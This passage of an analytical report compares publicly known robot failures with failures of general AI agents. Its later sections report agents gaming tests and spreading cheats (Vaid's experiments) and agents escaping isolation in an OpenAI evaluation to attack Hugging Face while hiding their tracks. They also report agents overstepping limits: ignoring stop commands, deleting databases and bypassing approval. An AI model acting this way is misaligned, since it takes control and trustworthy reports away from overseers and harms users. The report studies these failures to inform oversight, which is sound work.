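A maker can apply for an exemption, but the application covers ownership, suppliers and plans to manufacture in the United States, not security. Justin Stewart, a security specialist quoted in Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*, noted that it has no questions about encryption or what happens to an owner's data when the robot is sold. Matic, an American maker, has since received an exemption that depends on its plan to move production to the United States and on continued vetting. A robot made in the United States could have the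 same server flaw as the Romo and still fall outside the ban.

The ban could make some homes less secure. Foreign-made robots that the FCC has already approved may receive security updates only until 1 January 2029, unless the agency extends the deadline. DJI and SharkNinja could fix their flaws on their servers, but other flaws are in the robot itself. When CISA warned about two Eufy vacuums in 2026, owners had to install new software to fix them. The FCC is also developing a voluntary cybersecurity label for home devices, the Cyber Trust Mark.

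European rules address security more directly. Since August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment sold in the EU has had to protect personal data. The Romo went on sale in Europe two months later, and DJI says it holds certificates for this requirement and two other security standards. But the rules apply to the device, so a laboratory could find nothing wrong with the robot even though the company's servers accepted the wrong credentials.

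The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by covering remote services that a product needs to work. It also requires makers to limit the data a product processes to what it needs for its purpose, which comes close to penalizing unnecessary images. But this part applies only from December 2027. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and give a first warning within 24 hours. A flaw like SharkNinja's, which a researcher found and nobody is known to have abused, would not trigger that duty.

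The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers training images. iRobot accepted in its test agreement that it was the "controller" of testers' data, which makes it legally responsible for collecting the data for legitimate purposes and storing it securely. Testers outside the United States also learned from the agreement that iRobot might process their data abroad. American testers got no such notice, and several were surprised that their images had left the country.

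### Keeping images on the robot

In 2020, Ecovacs engineers described running recognition software offline on the vacuum itself to protect privacy. The reports about customers' photos four years later don't contradict this. A vacuum can use a trained model to avoid a sock without uploading pictures, but training a better model requires images from somewhere. Running recognition on the robot therefore doesn't protect the privacy of the people whose pictures were used for training.

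Storing data on the robot also does not protect it if the robot transmits it. DroneXL had praised the Romo at its European launch for keeping room maps on the device instead of in the cloud. Azdoufal could still produce floor plans of strangers' homes, because the information passed through DJI's servers while the robots were working. End-to-end encryption would be a stronger protection, because only the owner's phone would hold the key to the video. Azdoufal could not have watched the streams even if DJI's servers had sent him thousands of them.

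Researchers at the Australian Centre for Robotics have developed a camera that scrambles the picture before any software uses it but leaves enough information for the robot to navigate. The technology writer Glyn Moody doubts that many companies will adopt such methods, because they are under pressure to release AI products quickly and cheaply. Many would adopt them if leaks were more expensive for the companies.

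Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in robot vacuums that work entirely offline. Owners can't use them to check on a pet from work, and the maker can't repair faults remotely, but a hacker would have to break into each vacuum separately.

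## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the robots had a reasonable objective when they failed. The vacuums that exposed people's homes, for example, were cleaning floors as their makers intended. The table compares all 17 cases. Companies publish little about their objectives, so most entries in the two objective columns are inferred from what the machines do and what the companies sell or measure. For products used at home, the operator's objective listed is the maker's.

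| Case | Robot's objective | Operator's objective | Class of failure | Who could have stopped it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet waste, Roomba | Cover the floor | Sell a vacuum that cleans unattended | Specification error (robot), oversight gap | Owner, out or asleep | Camera, rule to avoid waste, guarantee |
| Hedgehogs, mowers | Cover the lawn, turn away from obstructions | Sell quiet mowers that meet the standard | Specification error (robot) or distribution shift, oversight gap | Owner, usually asleep | Less harmful models, local night bans |
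| Strain injuries, Amazon | Bring shelves quickly | Items picked per hour | Specification error (operator) | Amazon's leaders, who knew | Some job rotation, no cap on picks |
| Curb cut, Pittsburgh | Arrive soon, touch nobody | Complete deliveries | Ordinary fault, specification error (robot) or both, oversight gap | Remote operator, with seconds to act | Unspecified software change |
| Reversing robot, Arizona | Same | Same | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published |
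| Mobility scooter, West Hollywood | Same | Same | Probably distribution shift and specification error (robot) | Unknown | Promise to yield or pull aside |
| Cyclist, Jersey City | Same | Same | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published |
| Jammed sidewalk, Chicago | Same | Same | Ordinary fault, perhaps specification error (robot) | Unknown | Nothing published |
| Serve bus shelter, Chicago | Same | Same | Distribution shift | Unknown | Slower driving near shelters, perception updates |
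| Coco bus shelter, Chicago | Same | Same | Oversight gap | Remote operator, who misjudged the glass | Rule against shelters, retraining |
| Amazon drones, Oregon | Deliver and land | Test new software | Ordinary fault | Nobody, once the propellers stopped | Several sensor inputs |
| Fire, Andover | Move bins without collisions | Dense storage | Ordinary fault, oversight gap | Staff, who called firefighters late | Lids, smoke detectors, heat sensors |
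| Fire, Erith | Same | Same | Ordinary fault or distribution shift | Unknown | Nothing published |
| Test images, iRobot | Clean and record | Accurate recognition | Specification error (operator), oversight gap | Testers, who did not know who saw the images | End of the labelling contract |
| Customers' images and break-ins, Ecovacs | Clean | Accurate recognition | Specification error (operator), ordinary fault, oversight gap | Owners, who did not know | Unknown |
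| Open servers, DJI | Clean | Sell connected vacuums | Ordinary fault, oversight gap | Owners, who could not tell | Server updates |
| Open servers, SharkNinja | Clean | Sell connected vacuums | Ordinary fault | SharkNinja, four months earlier | Server settings |

Only the case of the Roomba that spread pet waste clearly involves an error in the robot's own objective. The cases of the mowers, the curb cut, the mobility scooter and the jammed sidewalk may also involve one. In three cases, at Amazon, iRobot and Ecovacs, the error seems to be in the operator's target.

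Oversight gaps are more common. In six cases, outsiders don't know who could have stepped in. Eight of the other 11 had an oversight gap. The exceptions are the drones, which fell too quickly for anyone to help, and the two cases in which the company, Amazon or SharkNinja, knew about the problem and could have acted sooner.

The cases also differ in who suffered the harm. iRobot eventually gave its customers a guarantee. Wheelchair users at curb cuts and hedgehogs aren't customers, so their protection has depended more on bad publicity and local rules. This pattern rests on very few cases, though, and SharkNinja took four months to protect even the people who had bought its vacuums.

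### Labels a reader could dispute

Amazon's leaders had heard the warnings by 2020, so a critic could call the pick rates a choice rather than an error. The rates are a misspecified objective only in this report's sense of the term, which doesn't require a mistake.

The Serve robot's crash into a bus shelter counts as distribution shift, but someone who thinks Serve should have tested its robots on clean glass could reasonably call it an ordinary design fault.

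How to classify the case of iRobot's test images depends on what the people in them had agreed to. If the woman in the leaked photograph knew that strangers would label it, the only failure was the leak, which was a breach of contract.

On a strict reading, the drone crashes could also count as an oversight gap, because they were four minutes apart and someone might have diverted the second drone. The fact that nobody was able to stop the drones in time is a weaker reason, since it would extend the category to every sudden failure.

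### Why a wrong objective and a new situation are hard to separate

The mowers are hard to classify for a more basic reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wanted, and good evidence only in the settings the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who designs a robot to cross dirt and grass. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. Her reward gives no useful guidance about lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

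Inverse reward design works backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the rewards she might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in their own test settings:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

Here w̃ is the reward she wrote, w\* is the one she really wants, and M̃ is the set of conditions she designed for. The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

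P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

A possible true reward becomes more likely if a designer who wanted it would probably have written the reward Alice wrote. If two possible rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere she tested, we can't learn what she wanted from her choice between them.

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for each metre it travels. The direct route is 10 metres and crosses one metre of wet concrete, while a detour is 16 metres. The designer has written no special penalty for wet concrete, but assume there is a 10% chance that she would want the robot to lose 100 points for that metre. It would then lose 109 points on the direct route.

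If she tested the robot only on dry streets, leaving out the penalty didn't change its behaviour, so the chance that she would want a penalty is still 10%. The robot would then lose an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 109 = 19.9 points on the direct route, so it should take the detour.

Now suppose her tests included this crossing and she still left out the penalty. With β at 0.05 and only these two rewards to choose from, a designer who wanted the penalty would leave it out about 1% of the time, and one who didn't want it about 57% of the time. The chance that she wants it therefore falls from 10% to about 0.2%. The direct route now loses an expected 10.2 points, so the robot should drive across. The written reward is the same in both cases, but the robot should draw a different conclusion from it because the tests were different.

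By the test used for the 17 cases, driving into wet concrete after tests on dry streets is a specification error, because a robot with perfect sensors and the same reward would still do it. But the failure happened because the street was unlike the ones the designer tested, so it is also distribution shift. The test gives only one answer because its first question is about the objective.

Alice's robot is even harder to classify. She based her reward on the output of a terrain classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets. The objective is wrong if we count the classifier as part of it, but if we count the classifier as a sensor, the objective is fine and the problem is terrain that the sensor wasn't trained on. A mower's force threshold raises the same question, because we can't tell from it what the maker would have wanted the mower to do when it encountered a hedgehog.

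Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grids. The design maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot chose routes based on how they scored under the worst of several plausible rewards, because averaging the rewards would ignore the uncertainty about them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the designer's reward literally, even when the designer had given it no way to identify lava. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier.

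However, such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that would be good. On a sidewalk, it might stop even more often than existing robots. The researchers expected robots to need a way to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method also fails if the true reward is not in the set of rewards the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can be wider than the set of rewards the designer could have written, so a robot could allow for a penalty that its designer had no means of expressing.

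### Five types of fix

The direct way to fix a specification error is to add a penalty, like the one iRobot needed for pet waste, but the new penalty protects only against the harm it covers.

A rule for a specific place, such as Serve's rule to slow down near bus shelters, can work even if the robot can't detect the hazard. Night bans on mowers apply the same approach to a time of day. These rules are quick to introduce, but someone has to think of each place, and that usually happens after an accident.

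Engineers might be able to infer a more general rule from such rules. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate reward for each environment, and all of these rewards are treated as evidence about one common reward. A robot company could similarly collect its rules for shelters, shop doors and railings and look for what they share, such as slowing down wherever there might be glass. No delivery company is known to do this.

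A **new sensor**, such as Ocado's extra heat sensors, helps when the objective already covers something the existing sensors miss. It can also introduce new risks, as the cameras in vacuums did.

**Retraining operators**, as Coco did, is cheap and fast, but it depends on every operator remembering the new rule.

A **changed target** alters what the company gains or loses. iRobot's guarantee is the only clear example in the table, though the limit on picks that Amazon never adopted would have been another. Changed targets are probably rare because they cost money every day, while a rule about bus shelters adds only a few seconds to each delivery. They can also do more than the other fixes, since a company that pays for a type of harm has a reason to look for cases nobody has listed.

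The remaining changes were mostly plain repairs, such as DJI's server updates. For an ordinary fault, that is often enough.

### What earlier surveys counted

Seventeen cases that reached the public are a poor sample of robot failures, so it helps to compare them with more systematic collections.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of ground robots used in search and rescue or by the military, covering 15 models. The robots typically ran for 6 to 20 hours before something failed. In one study, half the failures came from the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, and in another, 54% came from the control system. Frequent causes included unstable control systems, poor wireless links and designs suited to only a narrow range of conditions.

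In her earlier thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) classified 44 example failures as physical or human. Among the human failures, slips (such as pressing the wrong button) were more common than mistakes about what to do. Neither work lists a wrong objective among the common causes, partly because people steered many of these robots remotely, so the objective was in the operator's head. The surveys therefore suggest that ordinary faults are common, but they can't show how often autonomous robots have the wrong objective.

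*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies of how people notice and deal with robot failures. It divides failures into technical ones and those that arise from interaction with people and surroundings. Almost all the studies looked at technical failures, and none focused on human error. Most were indoor experiments with one person at a time, and only one took place outdoors. Researchers usually staged the failure, often by secretly controlling the robot. Because the review counts what researchers chose to study, it does not show what goes wrong when robots are used in public.

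More recent work tries to derive failure types from robots' records. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) gave an AI model images from just before and after each failure and asked it for the likely cause. A second model grouped the explanations into types. The data were 130 kitchen-robot failures (100 of them simulated), 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses from cars with human drivers, and collisions by a simulated office robot. One type for the office robot was collisions involving glass doors.

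Grouping the failures helped reduce them. When Gupta and colleagues collected extra training data in the places where the office robot tended to fail, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when they collected the same amount of data from all over the building. The explanations were less reliable. Another AI model judged that 76% of the explanations for simulated kitchen failures matched the experts' explanations, but only 57% of those for real ones did.

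This method can also miss problems caused by wrong objectives, because it starts from events that someone has already marked as failures, such as collisions. It would miss a robot that blocks a ramp without hitting anyone.

### Which failures become public

People share videos of robots that crash through glass or smear dog waste across a house. A robot that makes someone wait through three traffic light cycles is less entertaining and is rarely filmed. iRobot had received complaints about pet waste for years before one funny post about it spread.

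Suppose sidewalk robots block 1,000 ramps and smash ten bus shelters in one year. If the news covers one in 1,000 of the blocked ramps and half of the smashed shelters, the public record will contain one blocked ramp and five smashed shelters. Smashed shelters will look five times as common as blocked ramps, even though blocked ramps were 100 times as common.

Incident databases have the same problem because they rely largely on news reports, and they also miss events that were widely reported. The AI Incident Database page for Serve lists three incidents: the robot that drove through a police cordon, a low-speed collision with a Waymo robotaxi in 2024, and the Chicago bus shelter. It doesn't list the collision with Mark Chaney's mobility scooter, although his video spread widely. Two such databases can also differ widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)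 compared samples of 20 and 16 entries and found only six incidents in both.

This bias probably makes wrong objectives look rarer than they are. A crash is sudden and visible, and it often comes from a fault or a sensor problem. A robot with the wrong objective can do a little harm on every trip without anything that looks like an accident. But people who study wrong objectives look for examples of them, which creates a bias in the other direction. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the table shows how robots can fail, but not how often each type of failure happens.

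### One crash in a million miles

We can't tell how often a type of failure happens without knowing how many chances it had to happen. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a robot benchmark, sorts 4,772 failures by type and warns against reading each type's share as a failure rate. Three quarters of the failures among wheeled robots with arms came from a single set of tasks, so their most common type of failure partly reflects what those tasks require.

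Coco is unusual in having said how far its robots had traveled. After one of them broke the Chicago shelter, a vice president said the fleet had completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that this was the first incident of its kind, according to the article on the GRASP Lab site.

Take this as one crash in exactly a million miles. The best single estimate is one per million, but a single event could easily come from a much higher or lower rate. If crashes happen independently at an average of λ per million miles, the ends of a 95% interval come from two equations:

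- Lower end: the chance of at least one crash is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ ≈ 0.03.
- Upper end: the chance of at most one crash is 2.5%, so e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 and λ ≈ 5.6.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about one crash in 40 million miles to one in 180,000.

Even this wide range assumes that every mile is equally risky. The two companies in Chicago reported nearly 30,000 miles for 2025. At that distance per year, one crash per million miles would mean a broken shelter about every 33 years, and 5.6 crashes per million would mean one about every six years. Chicago had two broken shelters in two days. The fleets had grown by then, and it may have been a coincidence, but the risk is more likely concentrated in certain places and weather. Data from a million miles on streets without glass shelters would therefore be of little use for estimating the risk of driving beside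 one.

The figure also depends on what counts as an incident "of this kind". A count of every collision, or of every time a robot forced someone off the sidewalk, would be higher.

By the same arithmetic, Coco would need about three million miles without another shelter crash to be 95% confident that the rate is now below one per million miles. A shorter distance without a crash is weak evidence that the retraining worked.

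### Injuries from robots at work

Official records of workplace injuries depend less on what people film. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national register of deaths at work. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used employers' severe injury reports to OSHA. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) read through insurance claims. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea.

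| Record | Years | Total | With mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, United States | 1992–2017 | 41 | 7 |
| Severe accidents, United States | 2015–2022 | 77 | 23 |
| Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 64 |
| Operator injuries, South Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 | Not given |

The 77 robot accidents amount to about ten a year, a small number beside the 9,034 severe injury reports OSHA received in 2024. Most of the accidents involved robots fixed in place, usually in factories, and at least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The typical recorded accident is therefore a worker reaching into a machine that starts to move, unlike any of the 17 cases.

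All the American counts are probably too low, because researchers had to search short descriptions for words such as "robot". None gives a rate per robot or per hour worked. Suresh and colleagues found that yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period. Robots became more common in those years, so the risk per robot probably fell too, but the team couldn't calculate a rate because it lacked reliable employee numbers.

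These records are also poor at capturing injuries like those of Amazon's pickers. Overexertion makes up about a fifth of the claims in the Ohio study, but the study includes strains from repetitive work with a robot only if the claim description mentions the robot. A picker who hurts her back trying to keep up with the shelves may report the injury without mentioning the robot. Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so their workers' claims are not in the data.

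## Which lessons carry over to general AI agents

A general agent is an AI system that plans and acts across many kinds of task, usually built on a large language model. Such agents write software, sort inboxes and buy groceries, and some now steer robots. They have little in common with robot mowers, so applying a lesson from mowers to them requires separate evidence.

### 695 incidents with agents

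The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found little overlap between two incident databases and used both to study how agents fail the people around them. They searched 3,754 records for agents by product name, by the databases' "agentic" tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After checking each candidate against its news reports, they kept 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents in all, but all 23 fit the study's existing categories.

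Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong between person and agent in 200 randomly chosen incidents. They grouped these descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes. One incident can involve several modes. They also coded autonomy by the role people actually had when the failure happened. Autonomy was low if a person took part in each action (453 incidents) and high if the system took the lead while people only delegated, approved or watched (242). They coded 139 incidents separately to check their agreement. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes.

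All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, in different forms. In the most common one, with 261 incidents, the agent does more than its user asked. At low autonomy, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she wanted a more professional headshot. At high autonomy, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

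Every mode occurs at both levels of autonomy, but this is less surprising than it sounds. About two thirds of the incidents were low autonomy, so the categories are based mostly on those cases, and a broad category may include high-autonomy failures that deserved a separate one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the differences between levels may come from newer products or from changes in what journalists cover.

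The researchers draw no conclusions from their counts, which reflect what reached the news, but one failure mode is much more common among the high-autonomy incidents they counted. In "no timely intervention", people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it before it takes effect. It occurs in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and in six of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%).

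### Where the robot cases fit

Four of the modes have a recognisable counterpart among the robots.

| Failure mode | Incidents, low / high autonomy | Reported agent incident | Closest robot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 19 / 19 | Claude Cowork tidied a desktop and removed 15 years of family photos unnoticed | DJI owners, who could not tell that a stranger had access to their cameras |
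| No timely intervention | 6 / 54 | A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds | Amazon's drones, which fell once they cut power |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 / 17 | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop | Staff at Andover, who fought the fire themselves before calling firefighters |
| No effective repair | 22 / 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive, bypassing the recycle bin | iRobot's test images, which nobody could recall once labellers had shared them |

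The failed handoff has the loosest match among the agent cases. At Andover, people had control and used it badly, whereas the email agent's user, an alignment director at Meta, couldn't stop it from her phone. More than 200 emails were gone by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. None of the 17 robot cases is known to involve a machine that kept going after somebody told it to stop.

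Agents, like delivery robots, also harm bystanders. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system for its user when it removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore her place. Like Emily Ackerman at the curb cut, the member had no connection to the agent or its user.

The two most common failure modes apply poorly to these robots. In one, which accounts for 224 incidents, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it. That problem hardly arises with a robot lawn mower. The other is doing more than the owner asked, which robots rarely do because their abilities are so limited. A robot vacuum asked to clean the kitchen, for example, cannot buy anything.

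All 12 modes describe what a person could see, stop or undo. Wang and colleagues did not code whether the agent had the wrong objective, so their study supports the lesson about oversight but does not test the one about objectives.

### Why omissions can matter more as optimisation gets stronger

Theory gives a reason to expect incomplete objectives to become a bigger problem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, attributes omitted from the objective fall to their minimum. The theorem assumes that all the attributes share limited resources, that more of every attribute is always better, and that the robot keeps going until it reaches the best score its proxy objective allows.

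Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. No value can fall below zero, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the four values' squares at or below 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The starting values below are invented.

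| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because it measures the two things in shortest supply, and U rises to its maximum of 20. Further optimisation then does harm. As the proxy gains its final 0.14 points, diversity and well-being fall by two points. A weak optimiser that got stuck partway would serve people better than a strong one with the same objective. The designers could easily miss this in testing, since the proxy and U both rise at first.

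A robot vacuum rarely reaches the lower rows of this table. An agent with access to a company's files, money and messages has many more trades available, and a more capable agent finds more of them. But the theorem is about optimisation that never stops, and many agents stop once they finish a task. An agent can also protect some omitted things, such as politeness in an email, without using more resources. So we can infer from the theorem which direction a stronger optimiser pushes in, but little about how far a particular agent will go.

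Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to make sure the robot leaves a large and mostly unknown set of things alone. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy, which in the example they would need to do at the second row. Revision works if the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only when the proxy benefits, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions.

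Home robots mostly meet these conditions. iRobot had years to respond to complaints about pet waste, and the mower committee could add a child's foot to its standard without interference from the mowers. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds fails the speed condition. There is now evidence about interference too.

### Agents that look for a way round the test

None of the commercial robots in the 17 cases is known to have searched for a way to score well without doing its job. The Roomba that learned to drive backwards was a hobbyist's project. Among the 17 cases, the clearest example of a measure improving faster than what it measured is Amazon's light-duty programme, which was designed by people.

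Agents in 2026 do search for such shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade bypassing tests and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

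Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid found that the gap was explained by a promise in the teams' instructions to accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. When lone agents were given this promise, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no promise.

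The cheating then spread. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: agents take the label "accepted" as permission, and the cheat itself supplies working code. Agents can still see that code after a rejection, even though they no longer have permission.

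Robots with the same software share their faults from the start. Agents can also pick up faults from one another as they work, which robots do not do. After a Serve robot broke a bus shelter, for example, the rest of the fleet did not copy it.

The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and a single OpenAI model accounted for four fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Training can apparently prevent the behaviour, at least in this setting. But Vaid also cites work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model copies less may depend on the task.

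A larger case happened outside any study of cheating, when agents in a July 2026 security evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, more than stealing answers. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

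Both cases began with tasks that could not be completed honestly. At OpenAI, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Operators can therefore remove part of the cause by checking that a task is possible and by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports that it isn't.

The test used to sort the robot failures starts with who set the objective and in what form, which is also harder to establish in these cases. An engineer sets a mower's objective in code. A coding agent's objective could come from at least three places: the rewards its developer used in training, the instructions it receives, and the check that grades its work. In Vaid's experiments, an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would have written ABORT, so the instructions contained no specification error, but the check did contain one, because perfect pursuit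 of acceptance would have led an agent to cheat. Nobody could have told in advance by reading code whether a given agent would follow its instructions or pursue acceptance.

### When a language model drives the robot

The line between robots and general agents is starting to blur because language models can now control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model steered a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. A month earlier, the company had previewed its tests with physical robot arms.

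Robot control is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot controllers, ahead of every system designed to control robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground offers robot evaluations, so it stands to benefit somewhat from excitement about the field.

*Embodied First Exam*, which tested eight agents on 456 hard tasks in simulation, gives a better idea of how such robots fail. Under conditions like those of a real robot, with only the robot's sensors and usually no second try, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34%. For 391 of the tasks, there was also an easier version with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these easier versions and 30% of the same tasks under realistic conditions.

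The researchers then gave the agent back some of the information and options it had lost. Its success rate in these runs rose from 28% to 45% when it could look up the exact position of every object, and to 53% when it could restart, often from a saved point partway through. Being able to undo a mistake helped more than knowing exactly where things were. This matters for the comparison with the 17 cases because a coding agent can often restore a file, if it hasn't deleted the backup, while a kitchen robot can't restore a broken jar.

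The researchers divided tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge, putting a tomato inside and closing the door, and had other AI agents label the stage at which each attempt failed. Different agents tended to fail at the same stage, most often the first. Realistic conditions caused the most trouble in stages that needed precision. The failure rate for assembling something rose from 34% in the easier version to 80% in the realistic one, while the rate for placing an object rose only from 23% to 35%. These look like failures of skill and sensing, much like those of older robots, rather than attempts to cheat.

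However, the researchers took precautions against cheating that no maker of robot vacuums has needed. Before adding a group of tasks, they told an agent to pass them without solving them, and fixed the grading if it succeeded. In one group, they also kept each episode running after the robot succeeded, so that the agent couldn't just keep trying things until the episode ended. Another group mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones of the same kind. The agent has to refuse the dangerous ones, even when the hazard appears only during the task, and is graded on what physically happens in the simulation.

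Unfamiliar conditions also remain a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than some reports suggest. The Chinese news report 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes poor camera images as a fatal weakness of all four language models in another simulated test. It lists drops of 0.20 to 0.77 points, which are tiny if they are on the same scale as the overall scores, where the leader had about 76 out of 100. Another result in the report is more worrying. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles.

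Anthropic found that a language model's success at controlling a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller. If products follow the second design, each robot will have two layers with separate objectives. A language model will interpret what the owner wants, and a controller beneath it will track positions and avoid collisions. Investigators would then have to apply the sorting test to each layer.

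### Stopping a robot and failing a task

Robots usually stop when they are unsure, but a robot stopped on a sidewalk can leave someone stuck in the road. Microsoft has drafted a similar default for its AI models. Its draft code of conduct would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to a September 2026 article in THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The instruction to write ABORT in Vaid's experiments was much the same rule, and most of the models often broke it after seeing a cheat succeed. Such a written rule therefore has little effect unless training makes the model follow it.

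If the model does follow it, failing a task is usually a safer default for an agent than stopping on a sidewalk is for a robot, since an unfinished program seldom blocks anyone. The danger comes from stopping halfway. Even if the agent in the gym's booking system had given up at once, the other member would still have lost her place. Just as a robot should pull off the sidewalk before it stops, an agent should leave its work in a state that harms nobody, and it has to plan for this before it takes a step it can't reverse.

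An agent should also tell others why it failed. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with two of the 314 that saw an empty record. An honest agent's note in the record explaining why it had aborted made almost no difference. A warning in the team's chat worked much better, cutting the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

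An agent could also be designed to stop by default, like the robots in Ocado's warehouse patent. They may drive only while the controller keeps renewing their clearance, so a robot that loses contact stops without a command. The email agent, by contrast, kept going until someone managed to stop it. Expiring permissions could also help with a failure mode that Wang and colleagues call overextension of delegated authority. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, a coding agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access. Kiro bypassed the usual two-person approval, decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If Kiro had needed to request access for each task, a person might have had a chance to review that decision.

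### The sceptical case, lesson by lesson

A sceptic can argue that narrow machines tell us little about capable agents. Engineers specified the robots' objectives directly, and the robots choose among a few actions and cannot detect that they are being evaluated. Many of their failures needed only a new part or a software patch. A lesson vague enough to cover both a mower and a coding agent, such as "supervise it properly", was already obvious without evidence from mowers. The robots could also mislead us because their failures are easy to see, whereas the agents in METR's account looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions.

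Much of this objection is right. Where a lesson does carry over to general AI agents, the evidence comes from studies of agents, and the robot failures are only a guide to where to look. But some lessons carry over better than others, and the objection doesn't distinguish between them.

| Lesson from the robots | For general agents |
|---|---|
| Someone must know about a failure and have the power and time to stop it | Carries over |
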